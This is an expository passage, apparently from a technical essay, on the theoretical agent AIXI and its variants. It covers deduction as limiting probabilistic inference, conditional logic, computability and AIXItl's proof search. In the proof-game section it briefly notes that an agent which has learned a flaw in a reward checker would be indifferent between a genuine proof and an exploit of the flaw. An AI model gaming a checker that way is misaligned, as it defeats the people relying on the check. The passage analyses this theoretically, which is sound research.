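Stated exactly, Hutter's limit is that the arguments that preserve high probability are the valid arguments of classical logic, as long as none of the statements is a conditional in the sense of P(B | A). To keep the doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument with n premises to at most ε, it is enough for each premise to have a probability of at least 1 − ε/n. For an invalid argument, no premise probability is high enough, because in some possible situation all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An agent certain of being in that situation would give every premise probability 1 and the conclusion probability 0.

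Whether a doubt counts as "extremely small" depends on how many premises the argument has. A doubt of one in a thousand about each premise is negligible when there are three premises, but it undermines the conclusion when there are a thousand. If there are infinitely many premises, the doubts have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. This is why the Solomonoff prior can approach certainty that all ravens are black, while Laplace's rule can't.

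The lottery also shows that an agent cannot safely treat every statement above some probability threshold as true and use ordinary logic from then on. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery puts "this ticket will lose" above the threshold for every ticket, and the agent would then deduce that nobody wins. An agent can use logic safely only while it keeps track of how much doubt has accumulated. AIXI avoids this mistake because it never rounds its probabilities, but a practical program that stores its confident conclusions as facts might make it.

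Adams and Levine's 1975 paper *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* attributes people's ability to reason from many uncertain premises to redundancy, meaning that the conclusion doesn't need every premise. In their example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people which party they belong to, and 629 say they are Democrats. The reports imply that exactly 629 are Democrats, but one wrong report can make that false. The weaker conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats remains true unless at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong.

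A refined version of the theorem accounts for this by weighting each premise. If at least thirty premises have to fail before the conclusion loses its support, each premise contributes only a thirtieth of its uncertainty. Suppose each report has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The uncertainty of "at least 600" is then at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 21 per cent. For "exactly 629", the uncertainties add up to 10, so there is no guarantee.

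Most people would be far more than 79 per cent sure that the survey found at least 600 Democrats. They are more confident because they assume that the errors are independent, in which case the chance of thirty or more errors is well below one in a billion. Adams and Levine regard that assumption as inductive. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but its conclusion deserves belief only because of such an assumption. Their point supports Hutter's view of inference about the world, since even a valid argument from good data may be convincing mainly because of induction.

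The theorem's bound depends on the uncertainty of the premises and not on the length of the proof. If a proof takes a million steps from five axioms, the conclusion's uncertainty is still at most the sum of the axioms' uncertainties, because in the probability calculus every valid step is certain. Someone who could make a mistake at any step has to add "this step is correct" as a premise for each one. A one-in-a-million chance of error per step is then enough to remove the guarantee, because over a million steps these chances add up to 1.

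### Conditionals that do not chain

Logic textbooks usually define "if A then B" as "A is false or B is true", which is called the material conditional. It has a probability like any other statement, so the theorem about uncertainties covers it. But it is a poor match for what people usually mean by "if". When someone almost certainly won't jump off a roof, "if they jump, they will fly" is almost certainly true as a material conditional.

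The alternative is to measure "if A then B" by P(B | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces this to Frank Ramsey, who suggested that people assess a conditional by hypothetically adding A to their beliefs and seeing how strongly they then believe B. A planning agent needs this kind of conditional. AIXI compares actions by the probability of each reward given the action. If it used material conditionals instead, any action it was unlikely to take would seem almost certain to bring a high reward.

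Chaining is a rule that holds for material conditionals and fails for conditional probabilities. It lets one infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C". Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, gives an example in which Smith and Brown are running against each other for office:

- If Smith dies before polling day, Brown will win.
- If Brown wins, Smith will retire from politics.
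- Therefore, if Smith dies before polling day, he will retire from politics.

Suppose that Brown certainly wins if Smith dies, that the race is otherwise even, and that Smith certainly retires if he lives and loses.

| Chance that Smith dies first | P(Brown wins, if Smith dies) | P(Smith retires, if Brown wins) | P(Smith retires, if he dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
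| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999998 | 0 |

The probabilities of the premises can get arbitrarily close to 1 while the probability of the conclusion stays at 0. If both premises had probability exactly 1 and Smith had any chance of dying, the conclusion would also have probability 1. So chaining is valid when the premises are certain, but it can fail completely if they are even slightly uncertain. If deduction is a limit of probabilistic inference, an agent can't always reach that limit by reducing its uncertainty.

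Adams explains the failure by pointing out that the agent would withdraw the premise "If Brown wins, Smith will retire" on learning that Smith had died. The premise is reasonable now because Smith will probably live. Adams argues that, in general, when a classically valid inference leads from probable premises to an improbable conditional, one would withdraw at least one premise on learning that the "if" part of the conclusion is true. People rarely notice the problem in mathematics, where the premises are certain enough that nobody expects to withdraw them.

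He also gives a repaired rule. From "if A then B" and "if A and B then C", one may infer "if A then C", because

P(C | A) ≥ P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If both factors are 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9801. In the election example, the repaired rule needs the premise "if Smith dies and Brown wins, Smith will retire", which nobody would accept.

AIXI chains its predictions in this repaired way. To find the probability of a series of observations, it multiplies together the probability of each one given the whole history and everything earlier in the series. Because it never drops the earlier conditions, Adams's counterexample doesn't affect it. A system that learned "if B then C" from experience, saved it as a rule and applied it wherever B turned up would be exposed to the problem.

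Contraposition, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", fails for a similar reason. Adams uses the example of a game that will go ahead even if it rains. Suppose that rain has a probability of one half, and that the game goes ahead 98 per cent of the time when it rains and always when it is dry. "If it rains, they will play" then has probability 0.98, but "if they don't play, it didn't rain" has probability 0, because only rain stops the game.

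This also shows a limit of modus tollens. An agent that believes "if it rains, they will play" and then learns that they didn't play should not conclude that it was dry. The inequality for modus tollens still holds, but it only limits what an agent may believe at the same time. An agent that believes the conditional and also thinks the game will probably not take place must think rain unlikely. But learning something unexpected can undermine the conditional itself. This problem doesn't arise with the robot in the earlier table, because it usually keeps running and its failure to stop is no surprise.

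Even modus ponens can fail if its conclusion is itself a conditional. McGee (1985) uses the 1980 American presidential election, in which polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because Carter was more likely to win than Anderson. With made-up chances of 90 per cent for Reagan, 9 for Carter and 1 for Anderson, the premises have probabilities 0.91 and 1, but the conclusion has probability 0.1. The earlier derivation of modus ponens doesn't cover this case, because B there was a plain statement about the robot.

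Despite these failures, Adams shows that the classical rules are safe when the conclusion contains no conditional, even if some of the premises are conditionals. An agent that uses "if" only to reach unconditional conclusions about what will happen can therefore rely on these rules, as long as its doubts about the premises are small enough in total.

### An analogy and a limit

Rathmanner and Hutter compare the two kinds of reasoning in a table, which has these entries:

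| | Induction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of inference | Generalization or prediction | Specialization or derivation |
| Framework | Probability axioms | Logical axioms |
| Assumptions | Prior | Non-logical axioms |
| Inference rule | Bayes' rule | Modus ponens |
| Results | Posterior | Theorems |
| Universal scheme | Solomonoff probability | Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory |
| Universal inference | Universal induction | Universal theorem prover |

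Non-logical axioms, such as those of geometry, are assumptions about a particular subject. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. Rathmanner and Hutter treat it as the counterpart of the Solomonoff prior because each can handle any problem of its kind.

The table is an analogy. It matches parts that do the same job in two systems, but neither system has to turn into the other. For example, water in a pipe and current in a wire obey similar equations, but water doesn't become electricity however its flow is adjusted. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, is a limit of Einstein's, because the predictions of the two theories agree more and more closely as speeds fall.

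Some rows of the table do describe a limit. Assigning a statement a prior probability of 1 amounts to taking it as an axiom. If P(B | A) is 1 and the agent learns A, Bayes' rule gives B probability 1, which matches the conclusion of modus ponens. A statement with posterior probability 1 resembles a theorem because it follows from the agent's assumptions and observations.

The last two rows don't reduce to logic as uncertainty becomes very small. The Solomonoff prior gives weights to programs, and no reduction in uncertainty would turn those weights into axioms about sets. Universal induction doesn't become a theorem prover either. A theorem prover's answer is final once it finds a proof, but a program that approximates the Solomonoff predictions may have to revise any of its answers later.

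Rathmanner and Hutter also match probabilities of 0 and 1 with false and true, and probabilities in between with statements that are "true in some models but false in others". A model here is a situation in which all the axioms hold. The comparison is helpful because it shows that logic can also leave a question open, when the axioms imply neither a statement nor its negation. Probability adds a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one answer. But a statement that the axioms leave open doesn't gradually become a theorem, so this part of the comparison isn't a limit either.

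### Whether probability presupposes logic

The main objection to Hutter's claim is that it is circular. The usual axioms of probability give probability 1 to every tautology, a statement such as "A or not A" that is true whatever the facts are. They also require that when logic rules out two statements both being true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Anyone applying the axioms must therefore already know which statements are tautologies and which contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and probability accepts that probability theory presupposes classical logic in this sense. The proof of the theorem about uncertainties also used the notion of a valid argument, and Cox started from Boolean algebra.

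If logic is there from the beginning, it is hard to see how it could appear only when uncertainty becomes very small. Tautologies have probability 1 before an agent gathers any evidence. The encyclopedia also mentions versions of probability theory built on other logics, including intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "A or not A" as a general law. The logic found at the limit therefore depends on the logic assumed at the start, so the limit can't show that classical logic is the right one.

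Part of the objection rests on a confusion about what "special case" means. Mathematicians define fractions using whole numbers, and whole numbers are still a special case of fractions. Similarly, we can define probability using logic and then recover logic as the case in which every probability is 0 or 1. This isn't viciously circular, but recovering logic this way doesn't explain where it came from.

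The best reply distinguishes logic as a constraint on belief from logic as a method of inference. As a constraint, logic determines which combinations of probabilities are allowed. For example, nobody should think "A and B" more probable than A. As a method, logic is a procedure for deriving some sentences from others, such as deriving "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The axioms of probability include the constraint but not the method. Hutter's claim is about the method, since he says that AIXI's architecture contains no deductive reasoning and that agents draw conclusions about the world in some other way.

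The Solomonoff prior never assigns "the next two symbols are ones" a higher probability than "the next symbol is a one", even though it has no built-in rule for "and". Every program that prints 11 next also prints 1 next, so the total weight of the programs for 11 can't exceed the total for 1. Hutter used deductive logic to define AIXI and prove theorems about it, but AIXI doesn't need to perform those deductions itself.

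This reply keeps a narrower version of Hutter's claim. Deduction, when used to reach conclusions about the world, is a limiting case of probabilistic inference, with the exceptions that Adams and McGee found. The laws of logic are not a limiting case, because they hold for the agent's beliefs at every level of uncertainty.

The reply also works less well for mathematics. If a mathematical statement follows from the axioms, the constraint requires an agent that is certain of the axioms to give the statement probability 1, even if nobody has found a proof. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that doubt about such a statement comes from limited reasoning ability, not missing information, and that the usual arguments for the rules of probability may not apply to it. More observations wouldn't necessarily remove the doubt. A reasoner with limited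 time also needs a method of working out what follows from the axioms.

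## Deductive work that AIXI's definition already does

AIXI needs no method for deducing what follows from its beliefs, because its definition refers directly to what programs print, however long it would take to find out. It therefore acts on many conclusions that other reasoners could reach only by deduction. These conclusions enter the definition where AIXI runs programs, drops the refuted ones, and plans.

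### Running, refuting and planning

Suppose the environment is a calculator, and a short multiplication program has gained nearly all the weight. AIXI then predicts 14,664 for 312 × 47, even if nobody has entered those numbers before. A person would deduce the answer by applying general rules to a particular case, whereas AIXI predicts what the program prints. A step-by-step record of the program's run would be a proof that it prints 14,664, because each line would follow from the previous one by the machine's fixed rules, but AIXI's definition uses only the last line.

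Now suppose the calculator shows a number other than 14,664. If the multiplication program were the environment, the display would read 14,664, so that program isn't the environment. This inference is modus tollens, and AIXI gets the same result by giving the refuted program zero weight.

Planning does the work of a proof by cases. Take a game in which two players alternately remove one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A mathematician could prove that the first player wins by taking one counter, because there is a winning answer to each of the opponent's two replies. Expectimax finds the same move by arithmetic. In this table, a win pays 1 and the opponent chooses at random:

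| First move | Opponent then takes one | Opponent then takes two | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Two left: take both and win | One left: take it and win | 1 |
| Take two | One left: take it and win | Opponent has won | 0.5 |

An expected reward of exactly 1 means the agent can win against every reply with nonzero probability. Taking the maximum corresponds to "there is a move", and averaging corresponds to "for every reply". For longer games, expectimax determines whether statements of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that…" are true. These are hard to prove by hand because the number of cases multiplies at every turn.

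This deductive work is part of the mathematics that defines AIXI's behaviour. Some advocates of the theory conclude that deduction emerges automatically from a simple planning algorithm once the agent has induction. They are right that planning reveals consequences of a learned program that nobody has observed, but "emerges" is slightly misleading. The word better fits learning from a teacher's examples, which appears in AIXI's behaviour without being written into its definition. Some of the deductive work also does not depend on planning, since even an agent that looks only one cycle ahead runs programs and drops the refuted ones.

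### Chess and the travelling salesman

Hutter discusses two problems in which simple facts have complicated consequences. In the first, an agent plays chess against a perfect opponent, and a teacher tells it only at the end whether it has won. If the agent knows this environment from the start, it plays minimax, choosing the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest replies.

AIXI has to learn the rules of chess over many games. Hutter expects it to learn first which moves are illegal, if an illegal move loses the game at once. It then learns which positions lose, and which positions lead to those, so it can delay losing. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is rewarded. Once AIXI has the complete rules, Hutter writes, it "will right away reason that playing minimax is best" and beat every grandmaster from then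 on.

Once AIXI has learned the rules of chess, it needs no separate reasoning or further cycles to play well, whereas people can learn the rules in an afternoon and spend a lifetime working out what follows from them. Hutter admits that this argument is informal, and it also needs an assumption about the opponent, because the rules don't determine how anyone plays. AIXI plays minimax if it expects perfect replies. Against a weaker player, Hutter expects it to exploit the weaknesses, possibly with moves that a perfect opponent would punish.

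The second problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 20 towns there are about 61 quadrillion trips. An agent that knows the distances gives the shortest trip on its first move, because the definition of its action already includes comparing them all. Hutter doesn't count this as a solution. He points out that handing the problem to AIXI only replaces a difficult calculation with an impossible one.

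He also calls the problem nontrivial for AIXI, which isn't given the distances. It proposes a trip, learns its length and tries again. If AIXI has become confident that the length of a trip is a sum of fixed distances between towns, it can deduce the lengths of all trips from those of 171 well-chosen ones, and then pick the shortest without having tried it. That confidence has to come from induction. Any lengths for those 171 trips would fit some set of distances (if negative ones are allowed), so only correct predictions about further trips support the pattern.

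### A game of proofs

The same can happen when the subject is logic. Suppose in each cycle the environment displays a sentence and the agent answers with n bits. The reward is 1 if the bits encode a valid proof of the sentence from certain axioms, and 0 otherwise. Shorter proofs can be padded to n bits. Checking a proof is mechanical, since each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a listed rule. The environment is therefore an ordinary program, C.

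Let w be C's scaled weight and m the number of cycles left, and suppose every sentence displayed has an n-bit proof.

- Giving a valid proof in every cycle is worth at least wm, because C would pay 1 each time.
- Any plan that begins with an invalid answer is worth at most w(m − 1) + (1 − w)m, which equals m − w. C pays nothing in the first cycle, and no hypothesis pays more than 1 per cycle.

The first value is larger whenever w is greater than m/(m + 1). C must have more than half the weight with one cycle left, and just over 99 per cent with 100 left. When w is above this threshold, AIXI always answers with a valid proof.

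AIXI compares all 2^n possible answers and picks the best one according to C, without deriving the sentence from the axioms. The rules of inference appear only inside C, as part of a description of the environment. If n is 1,000, there are about 10^301 answers to compare. A computer with enough time could compare them too, so the game requires nothing uncomputable once C is known.

AIXI finds only an answer that C would accept. If the real checker has a flaw that lets some invalid proofs through, and AIXI has learned that flaw, it is indifferent between a real proof and a string that exploits the flaw, because both yield a reward of 1. Its confidence that the environment will accept the answer is also only as good as its inductive evidence for C.

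That evidence is hard to get from rewards alone. Random strings are almost never proofs, so an agent that starts by guessing receives a long series of zeros. A program that always outputs reward 0 predicts them just as well as C and is much shorter. If C is 2,000 bits longer, the odds against it are 2^2000 to 1, and further zeros don't change them.

Examples help AIXI far more than rewards alone, as Hutter explains in his account of how it learns from a teacher. If the observations include questions paired with correct answers, short programs for the observations have to encode the relation between them, so AIXI learns the relation without any reward. Each example can carry many bits, so AIXI can need far fewer examples than the relation has bits of complexity. It then needs rewards only to learn that it should supply the missing answer, which takes very little information. With rewards of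 0 or 1 and no examples, it needs at least about as many cycles as the relation has bits of complexity, and usually many more because early successes are rare.

A teacher of the proof game would therefore show the agent sentences with their proofs, starting with very short proofs. As Hutter advises for chess, the teacher would also reward roughly the better half of the agent's moves and raise the standard as the agent improves, because feedback is most informative when both results are equally likely. Failed attempts are also useful, because if a proof that infers A from "if A then B" and "B" earns 0, that result rules out every program that would have given it a positive reward.

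### Logical omniscience

Getting these results without a method requires logical omniscience, the idealization that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. A program that calculates the 10^100th digit of π before it prints anything gets the same weight in AIXI's mixture as an equally long program that prints at once. AIXI never has a hypothesis whose predictions it has yet to work out, so it has no use for a theory of logical uncertainty.

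In one respect AIXI knows more than deduction could tell it. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, construct a prior under which AIXI's choice depends on whether a given program ever stops:

1. An environment behaves like the universal mixture ξ until the agent has seen n ones and then a zero.
2. From then on, action α pays 0.5 forever.
3. Action β pays 1 forever if program number n eventually stops. If the program never stops, the environment goes silent and pays nothing more.
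4. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of 1/8. It is still a universal mixture.
5. In the environment, the right action is better by at least 0.5, which contributes 1/4 to the difference in value. The other part of the prior can reduce this by at most 1/8.

The right action is therefore better by at least 1/8, so any agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value must choose β exactly when program n stops. Anyone who could calculate such an agent's actions could solve the halting problem.

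This is more than an ideal theorem prover could do. For any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some programs run forever although the system can't prove it. AIXI with this prior chooses correctly for those programs too, because its definition depends on whether a program halts, even if no one can prove it. The construction requires a specially chosen universal machine, so it doesn't show that AIXI faces such choices on every machine.

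### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could implement an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows that policy and reward 1 forever after it deviates. This environment has a fixed positive weight in AIXI's mixture, so the value of deviating is always at least that weight. But after receiving only zero reward for long enough, AIXI would expect less than that from continuing. It would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

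Uncomputable problems differ in difficulty, and the arithmetical hierarchy sorts them into levels. Computable problems are at level Δ₁ and limit-computable ones at Δ₂. Problems at Δ₃ are limit-computable for a machine that can consult a device that solves the halting problem, and Δ₄ needs a stronger device still. The probability that M gives to the next symbol is at Δ₂. For agents, Leike and Hutter prove these upper limits:

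| Agent | Always within ε of the best value | Exactly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with their revised definition of value | Δ₂ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |

Exact optimality is harder because of ties. A program can approximate the values of two actions increasingly well. If the values differ, the estimates eventually separate and the program's choice settles, but if they are equal, the estimates may keep overtaking each other and the choice may switch forever. A rule such as "in a tie, go left" doesn't help, because the program would first have to detect the tie. An agent can avoid the problem by accepting any action within ε of the best.

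Hutter remarked in 2003 that successive answers converge on AIXI's action, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) likewise describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable. For a finite lifetime, this is right wherever one action is strictly better than the others, but the argument doesn't cover ties.

When the horizon is infinite, the original definition also ignores rewards in futures where the environment eventually stops responding. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while β gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. The original definition assigns β the higher value. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward when it arrives, so it assigns α the higher value. The revision also makes the ε-optimal agent, which stays within ε of the best value, limit-computable.

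If AIXI's lifetime is fixed and finite, only finitely many histories are possible, so a finite table could list its action for each. Some program contains that table, which makes the policy computable, but this is useless because nobody knows which program it is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) therefore ask how hard it is to compute the right policy when the lifetime is an input.

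The abstract of the 2017 paper states that AIXI is not limit-computable, which is slightly stronger than the theorems justify. They prove it for the original definition with an infinite horizon and a suitable universal machine. For the revised definition, they show only that exact AIXI can be at least as hard as the halting problem, which doesn't rule out limit-computability. The paper also constructs an environment whose exactly optimal agent is not limit-computable, but that environment isn't a universal mixture. A program can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI in the limit, but these theorems leave open whether the same is true of exact AIXI under the revised definition.

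### Agents that learn instead of planning

Expectimax does much of the deduction in the chess and salesman examples, but two newer agents don't use it. One is Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies as a model of its own behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that a policy gains weight in this self-model by predicting the agent's actions well.

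To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of taking it now and afterwards behaving as its self-model predicts. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It maximizes only over the current action, while AIXI also maximizes over every later one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may be similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

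In a variant of the proof game, the agent can either take a sure reward of 0.5 or start writing a 20-bit proof, one bit per cycle, for a reward of 1. It already knows the checker, and exactly one proof exists. AIXI starts writing, because its calculation includes the best choice at every later step. A Self-AIXI agent that models its future bits as coin flips estimates that it has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing the proof, so it takes the 0.5.

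Yet Self-AIXI would have succeeded had it started the proof. At each step, the right bit has some chance of leading to the reward and the wrong bit has none, so it would have chosen the right bit every time. It has to learn this from experience. If it occasionally starts a proof at random, its self-model comes to predict that it usually finishes, and the value of starting rises above 0.5.

Random exploration also fixes a problem in the theory. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the 2023 proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper's own guarantee is for a version that acts randomly with a small probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that without such a change, Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead isn't enough to prevent this, since for any such number the agent still fails to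 converge with some computable environment and universal machine.

AIQI, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced in February 2026, has no model of the environment either. It predicts its own return, a discounted sum of the rewards over the next H cycles, as follows:

1. It rounds each past return to one of M levels. A return becomes known only after H cycles, so AIQI inserts returns into the history at intervals of N cycles, where N is at least H. It keeps N separate predictors, one for each possible starting point of the intervals.
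2. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about which return follows a given history and action.
3. For every available action, AIQI calculates the average predicted return.
4. It takes the action with the highest average, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

AIQI's long-run guarantee holds with probability one, given suitable settings. For example, when each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, AIQI ends up within 0.1 of the best value if it uses 1,000 levels, returns over 66 cycles, intervals of 104 cycles and one random action in a thousand.

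The proof shows how an agent that never looks ahead can come to act as if it did. As AIQI's predictions improve, its current action becomes nearly the best one, given how it will behave later. Its later behaviour improves in the same way, which raises the returns it learns to predict. Discounting limits how much the remaining errors can add up, and random actions keep the predictions accurate even for actions AIQI rarely chooses.

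The guarantee requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its own returns. Those returns depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions, so the requirement is circular. One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Both agents still have the consequences of their hypotheses without having to derive them, and still reduce the weight of hypotheses that predict badly. Dropping expectimax therefore doesn't remove logical omniscience. In the original proof game, where the whole proof is a single action, AIQI can find proofs the way AIXI does. Once the hypotheses that include the proof checker dominate its predictions, it compares all 2^n answers and usually gives a valid proof.

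Unlike AIXI, AIQI cannot combine known facts into a plan that nobody has carried out. Suppose it learns the 20-bit game from the records of a student who always starts the proof and finishes one time in ten. It learns that starting is worth about 0.1, so it takes the guaranteed 0.5 instead. AIXI could learn the checker from the same records and write the proof itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail in this way when the history comes from another agent's behaviour, even where some policy would become optimal from the same history. Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies implies that an agent planning with a mixture over the same environments avoids this failure.

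## Proof search in computable versions

AIXI needs no proofs because its definition already includes every consequence of every program, whereas a computer has to spend time working out each one. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a method that relies on the product of two large secret primes. A short program can decrypt the message by searching for the primes, so decryption is easy for AIXI, which ignores running time, but finding the primes is the hard part for a computer. Hutter designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, and its first step is a search through formal proofs.

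### Truncating the mixture

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep only the hypotheses that are at most l bits long and need at most t steps to calculate a probability. There are about 2^l of them, so the mixture becomes a finite sum, and the agent can plan with expectimax as before. Choosing an action then takes about 2^l times as long as planning in a single known environment by going through every possible future.

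Hutter objects that brute-force planning is not worth imitating. In chess, the truncated agent would do at least as well as any brute-force minimax player that has 2^l times less time, but such a player plays very poorly. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking five moves ahead for both sides means examining 900^5, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. Good chess programs skip most of these lines and reuse earlier results, but the truncated agent does neither. Simulating a strong opponent may also take more than t steps, in which case the mixture does not contain the correct hypothesis.

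Truncation limits the environments the agent considers but leaves its planning as inefficient as before. Hutter therefore chose to select whole agents instead of environments. These agents are programs that compute an action from a history by any method, including shortcuts and the use of information saved from earlier cycles.

### Claims that are never too high

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's first report on AIXI, contains the basic idea. An agent could run every program up to a certain length for a limited time and use the best output. The hard part is recognizing the best output. The ideal measure is the reward that ξ predicts if the program keeps choosing the agent's actions, but no computer can calculate this exactly.

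Hutter's solution is to have each program output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. Since a program could output any number, he adds a condition called VA(p), for "valid approximation", which is true if, in every cycle and after every possible history, program p's estimate is no higher than the future reward that ξ predicts for p.

The left/right example with ten cycles left shows why the condition is necessary. If hypotheses A and B make up the whole mixture, staying left is worth 5 and trying right first is worth 5.6. Consider three programs:

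| Program | Action | Claim | Expected reward | Claim too high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Left | 5 | 5 | No |
| p₂ | Right | 5.5 | 5.6 | No |
| p₃ | Left | 1,000 | 5 | Yes |

An agent that simply followed the highest claim would follow p₃ and go left. If it excluded p₃, it would follow p₂ and go right. VA(p) allows claims that are too low, so if p₂ claimed only 4, the agent would follow p₁.

The condition rules out only claims that are too high, because a computer can approximate the predicted reward from below, just as it can approximate M. It adds up the weighted rewards it finds in more and more environment programs. Rewards can't be negative in this construction, so the total at any stage never exceeds the predicted reward. A program that stops this calculation after a fixed number of steps has a provable VA(p), and with enough steps its claim gets as close as desired to the best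 achievable value.

### AIXItl step by step

AIXItl has three limits: t on the steps a program may take per cycle, l on the program's length, and l_P on the length of a proof. It completes the first three steps before it interacts with the environment:

1. It generates every string of l_P bits and checks whether the string encodes a formal proof of VA(p) for some program p. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
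2. It drops the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If the program takes more than t steps in a cycle, its claim for that cycle becomes 0.
4. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history, and each continues from its earlier work.
5. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. It adds the environment's response to the history and returns to step 4.

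The first step requires a formal language, axioms and at least one rule of inference, such as modus ponens. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl with the deductive machinery that AIXI lacks.

Each cycle takes time of order t·2^l. If l is 100, enough for about twelve characters of text, each action can require up to 10^30 program runs. A computer that completed a billion billion runs per second would need about 40,000 years to finish them.

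The proof search takes time of order l_P²·2^(l_P). The search runs only once, but a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. If l_P is only 1,000, there are about 10^301 strings to check. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of his time bound per cycle.

### What the theorem guarantees

By Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl's claim after every history is at least as high as that of any program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P. This is because AIXItl runs every such program and adopts the highest claim.

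Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p, but the theorem compares claims, and a higher claim doesn't always lead to more reward. Suppose p₁ plants seeds in one cycle and would harvest them in the next for a reward of 10. It claims 10 at first, but in the next cycle it runs out of time to justify a claim and outputs 0. Another program, p₂, would then sell the field for 1, and claims 1. Neither program ever claims too much. AIXItl follows p₁ and plants, then follows p₂ and sells, so it earns 1, while p₁ alone would have earned 10.

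A stricter condition than VA(p) would prevent this by requiring each claim to be at most the expected sum of the next reward and the program's next claim. Working backwards from the last cycle would then show that AIXItl expects at least as much reward as it claims. Hutter recognizes the difficulty of switching between programs and compares it to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He expects switching between separate games to cause less trouble.

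The theorem also gives no guarantee about programs that act well but can't justify their actions. A program might find an excellent move in time t but need far longer to show that the move has high value. Hutter doubts that good decisions can be made entirely without some process of justification, but admits that the justification may be hard to turn into a numerical claim.

### What incompleteness excludes

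Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. One can use this to build a program for which VA is true but unprovable. The construction starts with a program p for which VA(p) is provable, and changes it so that in cycle k it first checks whether the k-th string in a list of all strings is a proof of "0 = 1". If so, the changed program claims more reward than is possible, and otherwise it does what p does. If the axioms are consistent, the changed program never claims too much reward. But then the axioms can't prove this, because the proof would also establish their consistency.

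AIXItl loses nothing by excluding this program, because p acts in the same way and has a proof. But it does lose something when it excludes a program whose speed depends on an unprovable fact. For example, a program might save time by relying on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true but doesn't follow from the axioms, AIXItl may exclude the program and have no equally fast replacement.

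Incompleteness is not an obstacle for a single history. If a claimed value is below the value that ξ predicts, running the environment programs for long enough confirms the claim, and the record of the run can serve as a proof. Incompleteness becomes an obstacle when one proof must cover infinitely many histories. In practice, the limit on proof length probably excludes many more programs than incompleteness does.

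*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* still treats the axioms as a weakness, calling the formal system "another point of failure". It describes a "Gödel prior" designed specifically against AIXItl. This prior works for any formal system that can't prove its own consistency. AIXI already depends on the choice of universal machine, and AIXItl also depends on the choice of axioms.

### The fastest and shortest algorithm

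Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a second algorithm based on proofs, which grew out of his work on AIXItl. It speeds up the solution of any precisely specified problem. The user supplies a specification, such as a correct but slow program, and an input x. Three processes then share the computer's time:

- The first gets 10 per cent and goes through all formal proofs. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the same answers as the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps, it adds p and the time bound to a list.
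- The second gets 10 per cent and calculates the listed time bounds for the actual input, with more time for shorter programs and bounds.
- The third gets 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest time bound found so far. It tries 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each time it starts again with whichever program is then the best.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

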